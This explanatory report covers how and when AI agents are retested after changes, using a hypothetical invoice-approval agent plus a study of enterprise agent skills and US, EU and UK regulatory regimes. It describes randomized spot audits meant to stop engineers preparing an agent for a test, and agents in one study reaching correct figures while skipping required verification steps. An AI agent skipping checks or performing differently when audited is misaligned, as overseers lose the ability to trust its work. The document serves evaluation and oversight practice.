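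If changes to a process occur independently at a constant rate λ, the exponential e^(−λt) is the probability that none has happened by time t. It describes an agent's accuracy less well, because a change does not usually reduce accuracy to zero. In the earlier example of a sweeping rule change, expected accuracy would level off at 60%.

Both uses of the exponential need data to set λ. For the Italian help desk, plausible rates ranged from 0.06 to 1.8 changes a year. The probability of no change stays above 90% for 21 months at the lowest rate, but for only three weeks at the highest. A company that picked λ without data would be guessing the expiry date, and the formula would make the guess look more precise than it is.

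Under Baxi's other safeguard, random spot audits, the chance of an audit starts low and rises over time. At each step it is 1 − e^(−μs), where s is the time since the last audit and μ is higher for agents with more authority. With weekly steps and a μ of 0.05, the chance is 5% in the first week, 18% in the fourth and 33% in the eighth, if no audit has happened yet. The chance of at least one audit is 39% within four weeks and 83% within eight. Because the dates are unpredictable, engineers can't prepare the agent for a particular test day.

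For a fixed expiry date, the invoice company can use the formula from the previous section for how long a result stays informative. Suppose the agent normally makes errors on 5% of invoices and the company tolerates up to 7%, so a change of two percentage points matters. A test of 400 invoices has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If accuracy typically moves by half a point a week, the result stays informative for

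(2² − 1.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 11 weeks

The half point is an assumption that the company should replace with its own measurement. The formula describes gradual movement, so the expiry date does not protect against a sudden rule change. The company should schedule its full tests well before that date, so that a review delay doesn't force it to stop using the agent.

### The cost of frequent updates

If every change voids the certificate, an agent that engineers update weekly needs a full certification every week. The invoice company can't do this with new cases, because a full test takes 400 invoices and only about 230 arrive in a week. Even with enough invoices, 400 human decisions at €5 each would cost €2,000 a week, or €104,000 a year, which is more than the €60,000 it would cost to have clerks handle all 12,000 of the year's invoices.

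A rule this strict may also make the agent less safe. Engineers might leave a known fault unfixed or describe a significant change as minor to avoid voiding the certificate. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favorably.

The company can run fewer tests by collecting routine edits into one monthly release, with separate tests for urgent repairs. When it controls the timing of an update, it can also keep the old version running until the new one passes. That doesn't work when the process itself changes, because the old version is then wrong too, as it would be after the finance department lowers the approval limit.

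In a partial retest, the company repeats the tests that a change could plausibly affect. After an edit to the approval limit in the agent's instructions, it would test invoices just below and above the new limit. It should also test a random sample of other invoices, because the edit may have unexpected side effects. If an update breaks 3% of the decisions that used to be right, a random sample of 100 of those decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one that is now wrong. Every retest should include cases in which a mistake would be serious, such as known fraud attempts.

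The company should compare each new version with the version that passed the full test. If it instead compares each weekly update with the previous one and accepts a loss of half a point each time, the agent could lose five points in ten weeks without failing any comparison.

### How updates interact

Partial retesting assumes that engineers can predict roughly what a change will affect. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) provides evidence that this is difficult. The researchers tested two agent skills for dividing a company's revenue and costs among nine software applications. For each skill, they compared two versions of the instructions, two harnesses (Claude Code and Codex) and three models. They ran every combination ten times, or 240 runs in total, and checked both the final figures and the steps the agent took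 to reach them.

These are the average shares of checks that GPT-5.6 Sol passed on the revenue skill:

| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Longer version | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Shorter version | 95.7% | 82.1% |

A company that used the longer instructions with Claude Code could have either shortened them or switched to Codex without lowering the score. Making both changes would have lowered it by 12.4 points. Tests of each change alone would not have revealed this drop, so the company has to test the combination it will use.

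The effect of a new model also depended on the instructions. In Claude Code, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 4.8 raised the revenue score from 94.5% to 96.5% with the longer instructions but lowered it from 95.7% to 86.8% with the shorter ones.

Technical failures were more common with Codex, but they are unlikely to explain its low score in the table, since nine of the ten runs behind that score had none. The shorter instructions also left out content, including a list of tools and many exact requirements, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length. Vo and colleagues compared fixed configurations instead of following one agent through a series of real upgrades. Their results show that changes can interact, but not how often an ordinary update causes harm.

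The study also shows that a test of final answers can miss faults in how an agent did the work. All the final figures were correct in 175 of the 240 runs, but 162 of those runs (93%) failed at least one other check. For the revenue skill, all 120 runs produced the right revenue figures, but in 24 of them a main fault was that the agent skipped the required step of reading stored data back from the database. A failed check does not necessarily indicate a real problem, since the researchers wrote the rules themselves and some of the forbidden tools that agents used may have been harmless.

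If a new version of the invoice agent stops opening the delivery record before it releases a payment, its payments will still be correct whenever the goods have arrived, which is nearly always. A retest should therefore check the few steps that guard against rare, expensive errors, without requiring the agent to follow one fixed sequence.

Stored answers can also go out of date. Vo and colleagues' software calculates the expected figures from current data for each test. They estimated that if they had used fixed figures for the productivity skill, at least one would have been outside the permitted tolerance in 80 of 120 runs. Similarly, "release" is the wrong expected answer for a €7,000 invoice once the limit is €5,000. The invoice company should store the facts of each case and calculate the correct action from the rule it wants to test.

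Running the tests was fairly cheap, at an average of $3.58 per run and a median of $1.23. The invoice company will probably spend more on people's time deciding new cases, which makes it tempting to reuse the old ones.

### Why a holdout wears out

A holdout gives a fair estimate only while nobody has used it to choose or improve the agent. Suppose the company approves any version that gets at least 380 of 400 holdout invoices right. A version with a true accuracy of 93% has a 6.6% chance of passing by luck. If engineers submit one such version a week for ten weeks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 49%.

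Similar versions tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance of passing by luck alone is lower. But engineers who read the failed cases can write the next version to handle exactly those invoices.

The company could set a higher pass mark to allow for repeated use. With ten versions chosen in advance, requiring 385 correct answers would keep the chance of approving at least one version with a true accuracy of 93% below 5%. But a version with a true accuracy of 95% would then pass only 15% of the time, compared with 56% at the original mark.

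New cases are a better solution. The company can collect 400 invoices in 12 days and have reviewers decide them without seeing the agent's actions. It should use these cases for one approval, then move them to a regression set, which engineers may run as often as they like to check whether an update has broken anything. A good score on that set is no longer an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Hsu and colleagues propose a similar precaution for comparisons between institutions, in which an independent assessor uses a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time.

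Under a version-bound certificate, the old approval ends when the company switches to a new language model. Because the new model's training data may cover the old test period, the company can use its stored invoices only to look for obvious failures. It should base the new approval on invoices that arrived after the model's release.

### Triggers for the invoice agent

The limits in the table below use the figures from earlier examples, and a real company would need to adjust them. The alarm at six errors in 50 reviews gives about two false alarms a year, so the company should expect some investigations to find nothing. Restricting the agent to proposals and having clerks make every decision costs about €1,150 a week in clerks' time. That is enough to make it worth retesting quickly, but probably much less than the cost of letting a faulty agent release payments. Each row also needs a named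 person who can restrict the agent without waiting for a committee.

| Signal | Limit | Action in the meantime | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning comparison of the agent's instructions with finance policy | Any difference in a rule the agent uses | Clerks decide every invoice the changed rule could affect | 60 invoices around the new limit, including some received before the change, and 100 random stored invoices |
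| Edit to instructions, settings or tools | Any edit | Keep the old version running | Cases the edit could affect, serious-error cases, essential steps and 100 random stored invoices, all on the complete new configuration |
| New model version | Any new version | Keep the old model, or let the agent only make proposals if the vendor has withdrawn it | Full test on 400 invoices received after the model's release |
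| Nightly run of 200 stored invoices | More changed decisions than on any of the previous 30 ordinary nights | A clerk approves each payment | The same 200 invoices again, then a full test if the difference remains |
| Errors in 50 random reviews a week | Six or more | A clerk approves each payment while reviewers look for a cause | The affected kind of invoice, or a full test if reviewers find a real decline but no cause |
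| Payment of a fraudulent invoice or one above the limit | One | Clerks decide all invoices of that kind | All stored serious-error cases and new cases like the one that failed |
| Share of foreign-currency invoices | More than 10% in a month, up from 5% | Clerks decide foreign-currency invoices | 100 new foreign-currency invoices, then overall accuracy recalculated for the new mix |
| Request for a new task or permission | Any request | Block the new task or permission | Full test of the new task, and a partial retest of existing ones |
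| Time since the last full test | 11 weeks | The agent makes proposals and clerks decide | Full test on 400 new invoices |

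## What laws and standards require after a change

The invoice company can choose which of these triggers to adopt, if any, because its agent is not a medical device, the company is not a bank, and approving invoices is not among the high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act. Banks, recruiters and makers of medical software have more rules to consider. The table compares these rules with AIUC-1, the voluntary certificate for AI agents. A change in the setting means that something around the product changes, such as different patients or a new company rule, but the product itself does not.

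| Rules | What counts as a change | Does a change in the setting count? | Who has to notice | What they must repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A significant modification of the device | Only if the manufacturer modifies the device in response | The manufacturer | The tests in a plan that the regulator has already authorized, or a new submission if the change is outside the plan |
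| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned modification that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Only through monitoring | The provider, with help from the organization that uses the system | The conformity assessment |
| US bank guidance, 2011 | A material change to the model | Yes, as a reason to consider adjusting or replacing the model | The bank | Validation of the changed model, plus a review at least once a year |
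| US bank guidance, 2026 | The bank decides | Yes, in monitoring | The bank | The bank decides; generative and agentic AI are out of scope |
| AIUC-1 | Tests follow the calendar | Only if a scheduled test reveals it | The testers and auditors | Technical tests every quarter and an audit every year |

### Medical software and changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make them without a separate authorization each time, according to *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a summary by the law firm Foley.

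In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends a plan with three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and delivering the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumors on lung scans and wants to retrain it on scans from a new brand of scanner. Its plan might require the retrained version to find at least 90% of the tumors in a set of new scans and to do no worse than before on scans from older machines. If the version passes, the company can release it. If the company also wants the software to find broken ribs, it needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

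The FDA accepted such a plan in February 2020, when it authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

The invoice company could likewise approve in advance any edit that changes only the approval limit, provided the new version passes the tests around that limit. But a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, so a new rule based on the supplier's payment history would need a fuller test.

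Change plans also mainly cover changes to the product. If a hospital lowers the radiation dose of its scans, the images become grainier and the software may miss more tumors. The software hasn't changed, so its authorization remains in force. The manufacturer has to investigate complaints and report serious injuries, but somebody must first connect the missed tumors with the new dose. A manufacturer could list a shift in image quality as a reason to retrain under its plan, if it anticipated the shift.

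Zietsman considers change plans the closest regulatory equivalent to a document that states when it stops being valid, because they specify performance levels that trigger a new submission. This description fits changes the manufacturer makes, but it fits the hospital's new dose less well. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on change plans is final, while its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft. Neither document is binding, but the underlying duty to obtain authorization is.

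### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for systems with high-risk uses, such as recruitment. These rules would probably cover micro1's interview agent if an employer in the EU used it to evaluate candidates.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the EU AI Act requires its provider (usually the developer) to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn, if the provider described them in the original documentation. This exemption works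 much like an FDA change plan.

If micro1 switched to a new language model without planning for it, and the agent no longer met the Act's accuracy requirement, the agent would need a new assessment. If an employer made this substantial modification instead, Article 25 would make the employer the provider, with the provider's duties.

These requirements apply to changes in the system. At micro1, software and engineering roles made up a growing share of interviews in spring 2026. A shift like this does not change the agent, so it would not require a new assessment. Under Article 72, the provider would still have to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 26, the employer would still have to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider of risks. If the employer controls the input data, it must also make sure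 the data suit the system's purpose. In a comparison with US bank guidance, IBM describes the Act's monitoring as a way to detect performance drift and unintended harm.

Drift can therefore lead to a new assessment indirectly. If monitoring shows that the system no longer complies, the provider must correct it, disable it or take it off the market. If the correction is a substantial modification, the provider has to assess the system again. This takes longer than if the change itself triggered a new assessment.

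Under Article 44 of the Act, certificates from independent assessment bodies also expire, after at most four years for the listed high-risk uses and five years for AI in regulated products. For most listed uses, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves and receive no certificate that would expire.

Even four years can be long enough for a process to change. For the Italian help desk, the chance of four years without a change is about 79% at the lowest plausible rate of change and below 0.1% at the highest.

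Most of these duties are not yet in force. Amendments adopted in 2026 delayed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Systems already on the market when the rules begin will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using an old interview agent in a very different job market without bringing it under the new requirements.

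### American banks before and after April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, called on banks to evaluate whether changes in products, activities, clients or market conditions made it necessary to adjust, redevelop or replace a model. Under this guidance, a change in a model's setting was a reason to review the model, even if the bank had not modified it.

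The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve. The attachment, OCC (2011), gives an example of process drift. If a bank changes how it approves loans and its credit-risk model doesn't account for the change, the bank may make costly decisions before anyone sees the model's performance decline. The invoice company has the same problem when its agent keeps applying the old approval limit.

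The 2011 guidance also covers back-testing, which it describes as comparing forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. Under the guidance, good results on a holdout sample are no substitute for back-testing, so a bank could not rely on a random split alone. This definition doesn't state that the period must come after the development data, but banks will usually use a later one.

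Several other recommendations resemble the methods in earlier sections:

- After adjusting a model, the bank should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes.
- It should track how often staff override the model, since frequent or successful overrides suggest that the model needs revision.
- For models that make long-range forecasts, it should use early-warning measures soon after launch, in addition to later back-tests.
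- Its inventory of models should record how long each one is expected to remain valid.

A bank had to review each model at least once a year, but it could conclude that the previous validation was still sufficient. The agencies called full revalidation at a fixed interval "generally good practice" but did not name an interval.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

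| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model, how often it changes and practical limits |
| Testing on another period | Back-testing on a period the developers did not use | "Out-of-time" testing is one of several options |
| Changes in clients, products or markets | The bank should evaluate whether to adjust or replace the model | The bank evaluates whether the model still performs as expected |
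| Inventory of models | Includes how long each model should remain valid | Includes enough information to understand the risks |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific exclusion | Out of scope |

The exclusion is in a footnote, which describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving". It advises banks to use their own risk management to decide which controls such tools need. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. If a conventional model scores payments for fraud risk and an agent acts on the scores, the guidance covers only the scoring model.

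The invoice agent might also have fallen outside SR 11-7. Both versions define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a decision to release or escalate a payment is not obviously an estimate. In 2011, however, the agencies added that banks should have rigorous controls for approaches that did not meet the definition.

SR 26-2 is also weaker for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

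### The OCC's framework for agents

In November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap for the banks it supervises with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that earlier documents called artificial intelligence.

The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. An agent that releases payments would therefore deserve close attention even if its task were easy.

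According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may reassess the risk of the use before deployment and again after a material change. At both points, it may also document the agent's purpose, which systems it can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must review them. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

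Suppose a bank lowers the maximum payment its agent can release. This changes when a person must review a payment, so a bank that followed the framework closely would update the agent's documentation, which would give someone a good opportunity to notice that the agent needed retesting. But Morrison Foerster point out that the framework creates no enforceable requirements or new supervisory expectations, so an examiner could ask about the change but would have no rule requiring the test.

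### AIUC-1 and the calendar

AIUC-1 has a fixed timetable. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributed to the standard, describes quarterly red-teaming (tests in which people try to make the agent fail) and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells a customer-service agent, a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with technical testing at least every three months.

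The three-month limit is close to the invoice agent's 11-week validity window, but the two have different purposes. The company calculated its window from an assumed rate of change in the agent's accuracy. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are meant to keep up with changes in AI risks and in the techniques for reducing them, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare for certification. A common schedule makes sense for that purpose because a new kind of attack on agents can affect every vendor at once, whereas a lower approval limit affects one company on one day.

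If the limit fell just after a quarterly test and nobody updated the agent, the agent would make about 300 wrong payments before the next test (23 a week for 13 weeks). That test might not reveal the errors. The Cloud Security Alliance lists risks such as invented answers, hidden instructions, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful output. A tester could count a payment above the limit as an unsafe tool call, but only if they knew the company's current limit.

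A customer's changes are difficult to handle when the vendor holds the certificate. UiPath's certificate covers products that many customers use, each with its own approval rules. It would make little sense for one customer's new limit to end the certificate for everyone, so that customer needs a separate approval for its own deployment. Fin estimates that a full certification typically takes 4 to 10 weeks, which is too slow for a company that changes its rules every month or two.

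The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the standard, helps applicants fix gaps and runs the technical tests, while an accredited firm such as Schellman performs the audit. A company that both prepares applicants and tests them has some incentive to see them pass, which buyers should consider. The security specialist Zeltser argues that a certificate's weight will depend on the scheme's structure, governance and market acceptance, and advises vendors and buyers to understand these before relying on a certificate.

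### Time-ordered tests and drift on its own

None of these regimes makes a temporal holdout a general condition for approving an AI agent. SR 11-7 came closest with back-testing, but its replacement makes such testing optional and excludes agents. The FDA expects manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data, and the EU AI Act requires test data to be relevant and representative. Neither regime requires a split by date, so a manufacturer or provider could split several years' data at random, though it could also argue that only recent data are representative of current use.

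None of these laws and standards ends an approval simply because the surrounding process has changed. The main reason is probably that such a rule would be unworkable, because surrounding processes change all the time, mostly in ways that don't matter. By contrast, a manufacturer knows when it changes its own product, and a regulator can check the version number. A narrower rule would have to specify which process changes matter, and for the invoice agent this depends on whether its decisions use the approval limit.

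The organization that notices a change is often not the one that has to act. A hospital knows it has lowered the radiation dose, but the manufacturer holds the authorization. An employer knows it has started hiring for different jobs, but the provider did the conformity assessment. SR 11-7 was simpler for banks because the bank that changed its lending rules was also responsible for validating the model, even if a vendor had supplied it.

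Other safety rules account for the setting, as DO-330 does for aviation tools. According to Zietsman, IEC 61508, a standard for safety-critical electronic systems, requires revalidation when the operating context changes in specified ways.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the company responsible for an authorized self-driving vehicle to ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the standard for driving safely and legally. If traffic law changes and the vehicle keeps following the old rules, it can fail this standard without any change to its software. The government must also monitor how authorized vehicles perform on the road and can suspend or withdraw an authorization. In June 2025 it announced plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience yet of how well these rules work.

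The British approach judges a system by whether it continues to perform, whatever caused a decline. This is easier to apply to driving than to office work, because all vehicles on the same road follow the same traffic law. A regulator of invoice-processing agents would need to know each company's approval rules.

### The case for flexibility

Banking agencies give two main reasons for avoiding detailed rules. Banks differ in size and risk, so a procedure that suits a large lender may waste a small bank's money. Generative and agentic AI are also changing quickly, so a detailed rule could soon be out of date. The OCC intends to update its framework regularly for this reason.

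Some commentators accept this argument. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, interprets SR 26-2 as recognizing that banks also take a risk when they don't use models. It suggests that the agencies left out generative and agentic AI because no fixed framework could keep pace with them, not necessarily because banks could do without controls. The agencies have promised to ask for public comments on how banks should manage AI risks, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

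In an October 2025 comment to the White House science office, the bank trade association CBA (2025) had instead called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation, including for AI, and argued that clarifying it would reduce barriers to adoption. Under an exclusion, banks have more freedom but still don't know what evidence will convince an examiner.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 leaves many concerns about agents for bankers to resolve. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That increase is weak evidence of danger from agents, since few people used generative AI in 2021 and the initial number of lawsuits was probably small.

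Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, and colleagues worry more about what happens after a serious accident. Regulators currently have no common way to describe agents or compare them between banks. If an agent at a bank caused major harm, regulators might have to respond quickly with crude rules that also restricted useful agents. This is a prediction, but it appeals to the regulators' own goal, because waiting could eventually produce the badly designed rules they want to avoid.

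*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite course from the banking agencies. The vendor Certavixx Technologies makes a more specific proposal in a comment to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It asks for a structured safety argument before an important system goes into use, revalidation when defined changes occur, and an up-to-date record of the evidence. The vendor has a commercial interest in such requirements, but they don't depend on any particular technology.

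Regulators could let each bank choose its own triggers but require it to record them. The bank would state how long it expects each agent's test results to remain valid and which changes would end that period sooner. It could choose three months for one agent and a year for another, and an examiner could ask for the reasons. The 2011 guidance already included the expected period of validity in its model inventory, but the agencies removed that item in 2026.
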